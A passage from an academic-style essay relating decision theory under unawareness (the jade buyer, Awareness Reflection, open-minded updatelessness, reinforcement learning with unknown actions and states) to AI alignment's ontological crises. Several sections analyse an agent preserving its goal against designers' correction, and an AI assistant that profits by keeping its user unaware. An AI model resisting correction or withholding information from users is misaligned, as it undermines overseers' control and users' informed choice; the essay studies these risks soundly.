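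Using the AI's own motion seems to match the programmer's intent most closely, but the results are still strange. Two copies of the AI whose speeds differ by 100 kilometres a second would disagree by about 800 years over who exists in Andromeda, without disagreeing about any fact. The other options apply to an AI that cares about the programmer's reasons, and McCluskey finds it unsettling how little control anyone would have over the last two. All six seem somewhat counter-intuitive to him, though he doesn't claim that any of them is wrong.

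An eight-year error hardly matters if the AI wants a rough count of the people in a colony that will last a million years, but it could matter a great deal if the AI is deciding whether to send a self-replicating probe there and the answer depends on whether anyone there counts yet. The two rules based on light signals differ by five million years of births, so the choice of translation can matter far more than how precisely the AI applies it.

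Choosing the wrong cutoff for jade does little harm when the box and the payment are nearly equal in value. The jade buyer gave a probability of 0.45 to rock with more than 95 per cent jadeitic pyroxene, and 0.10 to rock with between 90 and 95 per cent. If jade is worth 1 and everything else 0, the box is worth 0.45 under the strict cutoff and 0.55 under the loose one. Since the payment is 0.50, she would refuse the box under the strict cutoff and take it under the loose one, but using the wrong cutoff would lose her only 0.05.

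Suppose a dealer learns that she uses the loose cutoff and fills his boxes with rock at 91 per cent. She would value each box at 1, but it is worth nothing under the strict cutoff, so she would lose her whole payment of 0.5 if the loose cutoff were a mistake. An agent that searches hard for the cheapest thing it can count as jade would find such rocks without a dealer's help, just as Wentworth's assistant would find the genocides that stay out of the news.

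## Consistency over time when possibilities were not foreseen

A dealer who knows the buyer's cutoff for jade can exploit a bad translation of her values, and he can also profit when she changes the translation. Suppose she pays 0.55 for the box, which she values at 0.6. (Prices are on the scale of her utilities, where the sure payment is 0.5.) She then learns that jade is two minerals, realizes that she cares only about nephrite, and revalues the box at 0.45. The dealer offers to buy it back for 0.46. She accepts and has lost 0.09 without opening the box.

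Each trade looked good to her when she made it, but together they left her worse off. Decision theorists often treat a willingness to make such pairs of trades as a sign of irrationality.

### Plans on a complete tree

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if she later carries out the plan she earlier judged best, unless information that she foresaw gives her a reason not to. Theorists usually define this with a tree in which the agent learns something at some branching points and makes a choice at others. A plan specifies a choice at every choice point she might reach, and she is consistent if she still ranks the rest of her plan highest at each point she does reach.

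Someone who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule meets this condition automatically. Beforehand, she values a plan at

Σ P(information i) × (expected utility, given i, of the act planned for i), summing over everything she might learn.

The act planned for one piece of information affects only one term, so the best plan contains the best act for each piece of information. When the information arrives, she compares the acts using the same conditional probabilities, so she still wants to do what she planned.

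Suppose the buyer arranges for a gemmologist to tell her whether the box holds jade, and the dealer promises to take it back for 0.46 whatever the answer. Her best plan is to buy the box, keep it if it holds jade and return it otherwise. The plan is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.784, which is more than the price of 0.55. If the box holds plain stone, she loses 0.09, as in the opening case. She foresaw this loss and accepted it for the chance of a larger gain, so it is not irrational.

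The usual arguments for dynamic consistency concern someone who can foresee that she will abandon her plan. They assume that her decision tree includes every later choice and everything she might learn before making it, but the buyer's tree did not include the discovery about jade.

### When the tree grows

Steele and Stefánsson treat the tree as the agent's fallible prediction of what she will learn and choose. They classify what happens by whether she expected to learn something and whether what she learns was on her list of possibilities. The table applies this classification to the buyer.

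| | She had already thought of the possibility | She had not thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| She planned to learn something | The gemmologist reports whether the box holds jade | She asks the gemmologist what she has overlooked, and hears of the two minerals |
| She did not plan to | She glimpses plain stone through a crack in the box | The dealer happens to mention the two minerals |

*Planned awareness growth* is possible, though it sounds paradoxical, because an agent can expect to hear of something new without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that one might mark such moments on a decision tree with their own symbol, such as a diamond.

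If we apply the definition of dynamic consistency literally, the buyer who sells at 0.46 is inconsistent. She would have planned to refuse that offer if her tree had included it, and no information she had foreseen changed her mind. The buyer who glimpses plain stone is inconsistent by the same standard, but she has done nothing wrong. We can defend her by using her old probabilities and utilities to work out what she would have planned if she had foreseen the glimpse, because she acts according to that plan.

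The same defence doesn't work for the two minerals. Her old attitudes included no probability or utility for nephrite, so they don't determine what she would have planned. She could have valued the box at 0.45, 0.6 or something in between without contradicting those attitudes. Once the tree has grown, the definition can apply to her new plans, but we can no longer use it to judge whether her change of mind was consistent.

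### Who could have predicted the loss?

A dealer who knew some mineralogy, and knew that this buyer would care only about nephrite, could have sold her the box, mentioned the two minerals and bought it back. He would have made 0.09 whatever the box held. A dealer who had seen plain stone in the box could also make a sure profit by selling it to her, showing her the contents and buying it back for almost nothing. Losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of incoherence. The dealer also can't repeat the trick with the same fact, because she is now aware of it.

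The case is different if she could have predicted the loss herself. Suppose she expects that a talk with a gemmologist would make her aware of something new and lower her value for the box to 0.45. If she regards her later self as better informed and otherwise the same, she has no good reason to value the box at 0.6 supposing the talk takes place. If she gives the talk a probability of 0.2 and expects to keep valuing the box at 0.6 otherwise, she should value it now at 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.57. She can still sensibly pay 0.55, but she should not if the talk has a probability above one in three.

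This is an application of Awareness Reflection, which Steele and Stefánsson also state for probabilities. Let P⁺ be a set of probabilities she might come to have through awareness growth alone. For any claim A that she can already consider,

P(A | she will come to have P⁺) = P⁺(A).

As with values, her present probability must then be a weighted average of the future ones if she is certain to end up with one of several such sets.

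They defend the principle with a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose the buyer gives the talk a probability of 0.5 and predicts that it would lower her probability of jade to 0.45, but her current probability of jade, conditional on the talk taking place, is 0.6. A bookmaker could offer her these bets.

| Bet | Price she pays | What she gets if the talk takes place | What she gets if it does not |
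|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the talk takes place and the box holds jade | 0.300 | 1 if jade | 0 |
| 0.60 if there is no talk | 0.300 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 if the talk takes place | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |
| After the talk, she sells him a bet that pays 1 if the box holds jade | | 0.45, minus 1 if jade | |
| Net result | | −0.075 | −0.075 |

The bookmaker needs only the buyer's own probabilities, including her prediction about the talk. He doesn't need to know about nephrite or anything else she has not thought of, so his profit is a better reason to call her irrational than the dealer's was.

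As before, the principle applies only if she has such predictions. It also excludes changes that come with what Steele and Stefánsson call epistemic interferences, such as mind-altering drugs. Even where it applies, it limits only how she may *expect* her beliefs to change. Suppose she assigns probability 0.48 to jade, 0.32 to plain stone and 0.2 to something unknown. She might think it equally likely that a discovery will change her probabilities for jade and plain stone to 0.60 and 0.20 or to 0.36 and 0.44. The averages match her present probabilities, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, although she is certain that the ratio of jade's probability to plain stone's will not stay at 1.5. Steele and Stefánsson take this as further reason to doubt that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement.

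### Paying to bind a later self

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a version for choices, *Preference Awareness Reflection*. If a person predicts that only her awareness will change, she should not predict that she will rank two options differently afterwards. They show that, under suitable conditions, this principle implies their principle for the values of outcomes.

No ordinary Dutch book argument supports it, so they argue from what an agent would pay to commit herself in advance. Suppose the buyer values the box at 0.6 but predicts that, once she is more aware, she will sell it for 0.46. She should now be willing to pay up to 0.14 to make the sale impossible.

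It is sometimes sensible to pay to restrict one's future choices. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a father who remembers the sleepless nights of raising toddlers might have a vasectomy so that he can't later be tempted into having another child. He trusts his present judgement because he is better informed now than he will be. By contrast, someone who pays to restrict her choices before discovering a possibility she hadn't foreseen would be stopping a better informed self from acting. That seems irrational unless she expects the discovery to change her in some other way.

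### Planning for discoveries to come

A person who expects many discoveries has to plan around all of them. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) replaces the ordinary tree with one that can gain new branches. As in Vierø's work with Karni, an act can have a consequence that is "none of the above", so two acts and one known consequence give four states in the first period. A discovery adds to the known consequences, and so to the number of branches that follow. After three periods, the tree has 618 possible histories, compared with 64 in an ordinary tree that starts with the same four branches.

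The agent can still rank complete plans, but only in terms she can currently describe. She can plan for discovering something new, but not for any particular discovery. Vierø therefore gives up on finding a plan that is certain to remain the best. Instead, the agent evaluates future periods using an estimate of her future utility function, which assigns the same value to everything undiscovered.

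Suppose the jade buyer can choose the box or the payment every year. She gives each year's box a probability of 0.48 for jade, 0.32 for plain stone and 0.2 for something unknown, to which she assigns a utility of 0.3. The box is worth 0.54, so she plans to take it every year. This year's box turns out to hold maw-sit-sit, and she dislikes it, at −0.25. If she now divides the 0.2 equally between maw-sit-sit and whatever is still unknown, next year's box is worth

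0.48 − 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.485.

She changes her plan and takes the payment. On Vierø's account, she is dynamically consistent looking forward but need not be consistent looking backward. She can maintain that her original plan was right, given what she was aware of when she made it.

If she prefers a 25 per cent chance of jade to a bet that pays jade when next year's box holds "neither jade nor plain stone", the model requires her to keep that preference after this year's discovery. The probabilities of events she could describe beforehand keep their ratios, which extends reverse Bayesianism to many periods. Her attitude to the unknown must also stay the same, so her disappointment with maw-sit-sit can't make her warier of the next unfamiliar stone. Vierø acknowledges that this is perhaps the most controversial axiom. Steele and Stefánsson's advice to learn from past surprises seems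 more sensible.

Vierø applies the model to the price of an asset, such as a business that makes plastic for water bottles. Someone might invent a new use for the plastic, or find that it is toxic. Either discovery changes what the owner of the business expects to earn and consume in later years, and so the price at which she would be willing to hold it. Prices and expectations of future prices therefore fluctuate more than they would if everyone had known all the possibilities from the start.

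The model covers new consequences but keeps the utilities of old ones fixed, so it applies to maw-sit-sit but not to the jade buyer's sale of the box after the category of jade splits in two. It also ranks plans without valuing the freedom to abandon them, so it leaves out the preference for flexibility that Kreps described.

*Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) treats this wish for freedom as the sign that a person knows she is unaware of something. Such a person is unwilling to commit to future choices, even through a plan that specifies what to do in each event she can describe. The jade buyer's plan, for example, could not distinguish new stones she will like from ones she will not, because it can refer only to events she can describe.

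### Does a discovery make beliefs ambiguous?

In *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022) let the buyer respond to a discovery with a set of probabilities, instead of the exact ones she has used so far, and judge each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. She starts with a single exact probability for each state. After a discovery, the old states still have exact probabilities, in the same ratios as before, but the new states may be ambiguous. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid interpret ambiguity aversion as a systematic preference for betting on old states over new ones.

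Suppose the buyer hears of two new stones at once. She gives them a total probability of 0.2 but has no idea how to divide it, while jade gets 0.48 and plain stone 0.32. One new stone is worth 0.5 to her and the other 0. If she divided the 0.2 equally, the box would be worth 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.53 and she would take it. If she judges it by the worst division, it is worth 0.48, so she takes the payment. This could not happen with a single new stone, because the definite probabilities of the old states would fix its probability at 0.2.

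This kind of caution makes part of the change in her valuations predictable. Compared with someone who assumes an even split, she never values the box more highly and often values it less. A dealer could count on that when offering to buy it back. Vierø's requirement of forward-looking consistency may also be too strong for such a person. Vierø grants this in a footnote and adds that it is far from clear how ambiguity aversion would combine with awareness of unawareness over a long period.

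### What does it mean to protect a goal?

Alignment researchers discuss consistency over time mostly as a question about goals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent will usually try to keep its utility function from changing. The agent ranks possible futures by its present utility function, and those in which it pursues something else will usually rank low, so it has a reason to prevent them. In his example, an agent that loves books would want to stop an arsonist from altering it to enjoy burning them.

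The agent protects its present plans from a later self with different preferences, like the buyer who would pay 0.14 to prevent a sale. The argument works well for the book lover, because its present utility function can evaluate a future full of burnt books. It is harder to apply when the agent changes its world model. The agent then has to compare futures in which it reinterprets its goal in different ways. If its present utility function isn't defined over the new model, it can evaluate those futures only after choosing an interpretation.

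The agent could try to preserve the text of its goal, the choices it used to make, or the reasons for the goal. These lead to different goals for the buyer who starts describing rock by its mineral proportions. She gave a total probability of 0.65 to rock with more than 50 per cent jadeitic pyroxene, and she weighted her reasons for wanting jade at 0.4 for toughness and 0.3 each for colour and ritual history. Suppose all of that rock is tough and green, and other rock has none of the properties she values.

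| What she preserves | Value of the box | Response to an offer of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| The text "jade is worth 1", with a cutoff at 95 per cent | 0.45 | Sells |
| The same text, with a cutoff at 90 per cent | 0.55 | Keeps the box |
| Her old choices, with whatever cutoff restores the old odds | 0.60 | Keeps the box |
| Her old reasons, if none of the rock has jade's ritual history | 0.455 | Sells |
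| Her old reasons, if all the rock above 50 per cent has it | 0.65 | Keeps the box |

Preserving the text of the utility function gives the least protection. In de Blanc's method, the old utility function U stays unchanged, and the map φ determines what it now applies to. An agent could secure its copy of U against all tampering and still reverse its choices when it adopted a new φ. To prevent this, it would also have to freeze its world model, which would make it much less capable.

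Preserving old choices comes closest to dynamic consistency. Reverse Bayesianism and invariant risk preferences both preserve choices among old options, and an *updateless* agent, which always follows the policy that looked best from its original standpoint, goes further. The weakness is that the agent made its old choices without knowing what it knows now. The buyer chose the box when she could not tell nephrite from jadeite, so if she cares only about nephrite, repeating that choice preserves a mistake.

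Preserving reasons seems the best approach for a person. It lets the buyer sell at 0.46 while staying faithful to what she wanted, and it explains why the loss need not be a sign of inconsistency. But the reasons must still make sense in the new model, as toughness does and ritual history may not. An agent whose designers wrote only the goal has no reasons behind that goal to preserve. A jade-collecting agent that preserved the wording of its goal would resist designers who had meant only nephrite and later tried to correct it, as the book lover would resist the arsonist.

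An agent would therefore need to distinguish a later self that understands its goal better from one with a corrupted goal. Under Preference Awareness Reflection it should not bind the better informed self, and by Omohundro's argument it should bind the corrupted one, but in both cases the agent predicts only that it will choose differently. Steele and Stefánsson avoid the problem by assuming that only awareness changes. An agent could instead judge a change by its cause, accepting it if it came from learning but not if someone edited its memory. That rule would stop the arsonist but not the dealer, who changes the buyer's valuation only by telling her something true.

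## Alignment research that uses the theory of unawareness

The dealer told the jade buyer something true that changed her mind, because he expected to profit. AI systems that bargain with one another could use the same tactic. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study an agent that commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed its choice. They want to keep advanced AI systems from making catastrophic commitments.

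### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can see that she can no longer turn. *The Commitment Races problem*, an earlier post that Macé and colleagues quote, makes the more general point that an agent can commit early to influence others who are learning about it. Its rivals can do the same, so each agent has a reason to commit before thinking the matter through.

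An updateless agent has an advantage in such a race, because later threats don't change what it does. But an agent that commits early has had little time to think of what might matter. For example, it may not have thought of the ideas about fairness that lead another party to reject its offers.

Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle a later discovery. A *closed-minded* agent ignores it and keeps to the plan. This is dynamically consistent, but it works poorly if the agent's original list of possibilities left out something important. The plan may even be impossible to follow if the agent discovers a rule that forbids a planned action. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior probabilities it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy it should then have chosen, rather than simply updating its old probabilities on what it has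 seen.

### Chicken against a predictor

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. He foresees perfectly how she will respond to each of his moves, and picks the move best for him. If he dares, Alice would rather swerve than crash. But if her policy is to dare even if he dares, he foresees this and swerves, which is the best result for her.

Now suppose there may also be a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. He might be irrational, but he might also have unusual preferences or have predicted wrongly. Alice cannot tell him apart from the ordinary predictor, and gives the crazy one a prior probability of p.

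| What Alice does if the predictor dares | Result against the normal predictor | Result against the crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | He swerves: 0 | They crash: −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | He dares: −1 | He dares: −1 | −1 |

She should therefore commit to daring if p is below 1/10 and to swerving if it is above.

Suppose Alice has never thought of a crazy predictor. She commits to daring and expects her opponent to swerve. When he dares, she realizes he may be a crazy predictor. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice asks what probability p she should have given to a crazy predictor from the start. If she divides her probability equally among the types she can think of, p is 1/2. Daring would then have been worth −5, so she swerves.

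If she decides that p should have been 0.05, daring would have been worth −0.5, and she still dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so she can infer that she is about to crash. She dares anyway because an open-minded agent is still updateless, and accepts this loss to follow a policy that is better on average.

The answer depends on whether p is above 1/10, which most work on growing awareness does not settle. Reverse Bayesianism does not apply here because Alice had only one type of predictor in mind, so she has no ratio of probabilities to preserve. Macé and colleagues regard the equal division as unrealistic and suggest that she might instead consider how evolution or a similar process could have produced an opponent who prefers to crash.

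### Exploiting an agent by making it aware

If Alice is open-minded and would set p at 1/2, the normal predictor foresees that daring will make her think of the crazy predictor and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by staying closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an opponent does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than its earlier policy would have done.

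To be unexploitable, she must dare, and she then loses 10 if the predictor is crazy. Under her revised prior, daring has an expected payoff of −5 and swerving has one of −1, so no policy is both unexploitable and optimal. The same conflict arises whenever a discovery changes an agent's policy in a way that is good on average but bad against the opponent who caused the discovery.

Macé and colleagues define two kinds of open-minded agent. One always follows the policy it should have chosen, and accepts that others may sometimes exploit it. The other does the same unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it uses its old policy. They prefer the first, because they think the second puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

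Their preference seems right in this game. If Alice had thought of the crazy predictor before the game began, with the same p of 1/2, she would have committed to swerving, and the normal predictor would have dared. Her loss therefore comes from the risk of a crazy opponent, not from the discovery. The worry is how she arrives at p. If she gives equal probability to every outlandish type she thinks of, opponents have a reason to behave outlandishly so that she will take such types into account, and they would then race to shape her prior instead of racing to commit.

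An open-minded agent might also choose to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would want this only if open-mindedness took more computation, if it expected that discoveries would lead it to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or if others would respond better to a closed-minded agent. For example, a fixed policy may be a more effective commitment because a rival can simulate it more easily.

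### Which prior, and which values?

Demski has extended the idea from new possibilities to doubts about the prior itself. The usual argument for updatelessness uses a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after it sees tails.

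In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), Demski (2024) imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. The updateless agent pays every time, for the sake of a world that it knows never came about. Demski also imagines an agent that starts with a 50 per cent probability of living in a world ruled by lizards, who reward anyone with a policy of refusing such requests. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses Omega on Earth too, however much evidence it has that there are no lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior also includes many worlds like the one ruled by lizards.

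Demski's remedy is to let the agent keep learning which prior it should endorse. Suppose programmers know the correct human utility function but have only narrowed the human prior to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic. They would want their AI to find out which is right and then drop the other completely. Demski argues that people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

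His example takes the utility function as given, but the argument also applies to utility functions. If the designers of a jade-collecting agent cannot say whether they meant both minerals or only nephrite, they would want it to find out rather than keep acting on a fixed compromise between the two. Demski does not extend the argument this way. Macé and colleagues ask whether agents should be open-minded about their values but leave the question for future work, with a footnote pointing to the discussions of ontological crises.

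The question affects their definition even in simple cases. Alice's payoffs of 0, −1 and −10 stay the same when she thinks of the crazy predictor, so she can work out which policy she should have chosen. But suppose the jade buyer has committed to taking the box over the payment, and then learns that jade is two minerals. She should have chosen the box if both minerals are worth 1 to her, and the payment if she cares only about nephrite. She can't follow the policy she should have committed to until she knows which utilities she should have had.

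The same gap matters if an AI system assists her. Suppose her assistant already knows about the two minerals, and its utility function gives 1 to anything called jade. If it stays silent, she takes the box, which it values at 0.6. If it tells her and she cares only about nephrite, she takes the payment, which it values at 0.5. It therefore does better by keeping her unaware, whereas the normal predictor did better by making Alice aware. An assistant that valued what she would want once she knew about the two minerals would have no such motive, but its designers would have to solve the translation problem that Macé and colleagues set aside.

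The post borrows a good deal from economists and philosophers in its treatment of new possibilities. It describes the game with several trees, one for each level of awareness, a method that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper developed. It takes the word "open-minded" from Wenmackers and Romeijn. Schipper also commented on the post.

### Learning which actions exist

Machine learning researchers have used unawareness for a different purpose. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. The agent may have to learn the probabilities and rewards, but it usually knows from the start which actions it can take.

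*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) drops that assumption. A beginner at a video game may not realize that some combination of keys does anything. A humanoid robot can have more than 20 joints or other degrees of freedom, so its designers cannot list every useful sequence of movements. The agent in the paper's model knows that it may be unaware of some actions, and it has a special action, *explore*, that may reveal one.

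Whether the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible depends on D(1, t), the chance that its t-th attempt to explore succeeds when one action remains to be found and every earlier attempt has failed. This chance may rise with each failure, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has fewer places left to check. It may stay constant, as when a program tests random combinations, or fall, as when a mathematician grows less confident that the proof she is looking for exists.

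Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent can learn to act near-optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … grows without limit. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee this. Suppose the chance is 1/(t + 1)². The probability that t attempts all fail is then

(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always more than one half. The agent has less than an even chance of ever finding the action, however long it looks. This is so even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward the action would bring. It is the reverse of the buyer's trouble with maw-sit-sit, since she knows the stone's name but not its utility.

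The URMAX algorithm stops exploring in a state once the chances of finding a new action on each attempt add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the overall risk of failure that the agent accepts. With one state and a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold is ln 80, or about 4.38. If there is an action to find, the agent then has at most a 1 in 80 chance of having found none. How long this takes depends heavily on how fast the chances fall.

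| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Attempts before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| 0.1 every time | 44 |
| 1 / (t + 1) | 121 |
| 1 / ((t + 1) × ln(t + 1)) | About 5 quadrillion |
| 1 / (t + 1)² | The chances never add up to 4.38 |

Halpern and colleagues conclude that engineers should design a robot's movements by hand if the robot would need an exponentially long time to discover useful ones.

### Learning which states exist

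*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the set of actions fixed and lets the set of states grow. In its example, a spacecraft has explored its home planet and then leaves it. The spacecraft chooses actions with a *value function*, which estimates the total reward it can expect from each state, but this function has no estimate for the place where the spacecraft has just arrived.

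Zhu and colleagues claim to give the first mathematical model of such unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning. That seems too strong, because the agents of Halpern and colleagues could also discover states they had not been aware of, though that earlier work treated discovering them as the easy part. Zhu and colleagues add a rule for the missing value. A new state starts with the average value of the states the agent already knows, and the agent corrects this estimate as it collects rewards. If the jade buyer applied this rule to her utilities of 1 for jade, 0 for plain stone and 0.5 for the payment, maw-sit-sit would start at 0.5.

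The average works because the agent keeps an upper estimate for every state, one that is very probably too high, and chooses the action whose upper estimate is highest. This leads it to try whatever might be good, but it might wrongly avoid a new state whose estimate is too low. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming a *homeland condition*, under which, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known one. The average of the upper estimates is then at least as high as the new state's true value. They show that multiplying the average by any constant below 1 can break this guarantee.

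They call the starting value noninformative to reflect the agent's complete lack of knowledge. But the homeland condition adds substantial information. It implies that exploration will probably never turn up anything better than average, so it excludes a buyer who finds that she likes maw-sit-sit more than jade.

They also assume that every action, in every state, has some minimum chance of leading to every other state. With episodes of 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and an accepted risk of 5 per cent, their formula gives a minimum of about 0.4 per cent. An agent then has less than a 2 per cent chance of missing any given state over 100 episodes, or 1,000 steps. They use this assumption to prove that the number of episodes needed for discovery is at most about the square root of the total. The assumption rules out the possibility that matters most in the older model, that the agent never finds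 what it is missing.

Their main result limits the agent's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. With H steps in an episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T.

The first two terms are the limit for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which knows every state in advance, and the last is added because awareness grows. Every term grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The last term is larger than the first unless A is at least H × S, though they describe the limit as comparable with the best existing ones. With 10 steps and 50 states, A would have to be at least 500, and with 4 actions the last term is about eleven times the first. The paper's main text gives proofs for the method but reports no experiments.

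Zhu and colleagues cite Karni and Vierø, but they do not use reverse Bayesianism, and their rule for new values comes from neither economics nor alignment. More importantly, neither they nor Halpern and colleagues have to translate values, because in both models the environment supplies a reward for every state and action, including the undiscovered ones. The agent only has to find out what the rewards are. The same would be true for a robot if its designers had already written a utility function for everything it might ever encounter, which de Blanc assumed they could not do.

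### Judging long-run consequences

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) applies unawareness to people who want to do as much good as possible, including by making AI safer. He argues that if every consequence counts, however distant, they usually can't say that one course of action has better consequences than another.

DiGiovanni starts from the fact that people think about the future only in coarse categories, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over". That category covers a future in which the AI fills the universe with paperclips and one in which it leaves humanity 1 per cent of the reachable universe. Someone might reasonably assign these two futures probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.2 and 0.8. He therefore uses a set of probability distributions over finer versions of each category and over a catch-all for futures that nobody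 has thought of. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. If it is higher under some and lower under others, the two actions are incomparable.

The jade buyer faced a small version of this when she heard of two new stones at once. The box could be worth more or less than the payment, depending on how she divided her probability between the stones. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's cautious buyer took the payment. By DiGiovanni's rule, neither choice is better, so she would need some other reason to choose between them.

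One reason for such wide sets is that people do not come across new ideas at random. Someone inclined to act may think more readily of hypotheses that favour acting, and a person's reading and friends also influence which ideas occur to her. If she thinks of a new way that a project could backfire, she should probably revise her view of the dangers she hasn't thought of. But to do this by Bayes' rule, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this danger, given the dangers that remain undiscovered. Schipper's rules for expecting something new avoid this difficulty by assuming that the conditions of sampling never change. DiGiovanni argues that nobody can assume this about her own ideas.

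DiGiovanni's main example is research on *AI control*, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He estimates that working on it could change the probability of a future locked in by rogue AI by −2 to +1 percentage points, and that of a future locked in by benevolent humans by −0.5 to +1. The work could backfire by making AI companies complacent, for example. If the benevolent future were worth 1 and all others 0, the work would be worth between −0.005 and 0.01. He also questions whether a future under human control would be better than one under AI, given how much the possibilities within each category vary.

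DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, because he thinks nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The arithmetic matters less than the claim behind it, since any range that includes both negative and positive values gives the same verdict. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, believe that no reasonable set of probabilities would make the expected benefit of reducing AI risk as low as 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate how badly such efforts can backfire. Someone might also reject an earlier step in the argument, by holding that a rational person's probabilities should always be exact or that unknown effects cancel out. DiGiovanni rejects the second objection, because not knowing which way the unknown effects point is different from knowing that they balance.

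The argument is most convincing for distant effects that give no feedback. He accepts that people can often be precise enough about local goals. In June 2026 he restated the argument in *Cluelessness* and invited critiques.

DiGiovanni draws on the philosophers' catch-all and the distinction between unawareness and uncertainty, but he also doesn't address how to translate values. His altruist has a value function that covers every possible world, but she can't describe the worlds in enough detail to apply it. De Blanc's temperature agent has the opposite problem, because it can describe the room in great detail but its utility function doesn't cover that description.

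## Why the two literatures seldom cite each other

Research on ontological crises and on unawareness seems to have developed mostly separately, although both concern what an agent should keep when its list of possibilities changes. DiGiovanni uses the theory of unawareness to ask a question about AI safety, but few others have done anything similar.

### A small citation check

One can test this impression by checking reference lists and *The Unawareness Bibliography*, a list of research that Schipper maintains online. The table counts entries on AI alignment for the works on unawareness, and entries on unawareness for de Blanc's paper.

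| Work | Entries | From the other literature |
|---|---|---|
| de Blanc, 2011 | 1 | 0 |
| Karni and Vierø, working paper of 2012 | 24 | 0 |
| Steele and Stefánsson, on belief revision | 23 | 0 |
| Schipper, note of October 2025 | 44 | 0 |
| *The Unawareness Bibliography*, February 2025 | 250 | 1 |

De Blanc cites only Hutter's introduction to AIXI. Karni and Vierø sort earlier research on unawareness into three approaches, based on the logic of knowledge, game theory and the theory of choice, and place their own work in the last. Schipper's bibliography includes one item from alignment, the post on open-minded updatelessness. Schipper also lists 18 related works, none of them on alignment.

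The sample is small. Alignment contributes only one reference list, which is too short for its lack of citations to the other literature to mean much. Ten central works from each side would be a fairer test. Schipper's bibliography is also an unreliable record of what he has overlooked, because he invites authors to email him if they want their work included. It omits Bradley's book and the papers by de Canson and by Wenmackers and Romeijn, all of which he cites in his 2025 note.

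The check supports the claim that the two literatures seldom cite each other, though some AI research does cite the theory of unawareness. In the updatelessness post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé and colleagues cite Karni and Vierø, Heifetz and colleagues, and several of the philosophers. A footnote to their remark that agents may be unaware of relevant facts also cites alignment work on embedded world models. Zhu and colleagues cite Karni and Vierø too.

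De Blanc's readers seem to have come mainly from the alignment community. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* is a forum post by someone who noticed the paper on a preprint server and thought it deserved a discussion. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises lists only the paper under further reading, and then gives a separate list of forum posts.

### Dates

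De Blanc's paper appeared in May 2011, two years before Karni and Vierø's article, so he could not have cited the article, although their working paper is dated December 2010.

De Blanc could have cited other work. About sixty of the 250 items in Schipper's bibliography date from 2010 or earlier, including the 1998 theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. A 2008 working paper by the economist Jing Li was probably one of the closest to de Blanc's problem. As Karni and Vierø describe it, Li starts with two given sets of states, one for a decision maker who is not fully aware and one for the same person when fully aware. De Blanc also starts with two given models. But Li holds the consequences fixed, so de Blanc could not have learned from the paper what to do with a utility function that no longer applied.

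The order of publication also can't explain why alignment work is missing from a note that Schipper wrote fourteen years after de Blanc's paper.

### Venues

Karni and Vierø published in the *American Economic Review*. The computer science index DBLP lists de Blanc's paper as a preprint, and much of the later discussion took place on forums, so an economist who read only journals would have missed de Blanc's paper.

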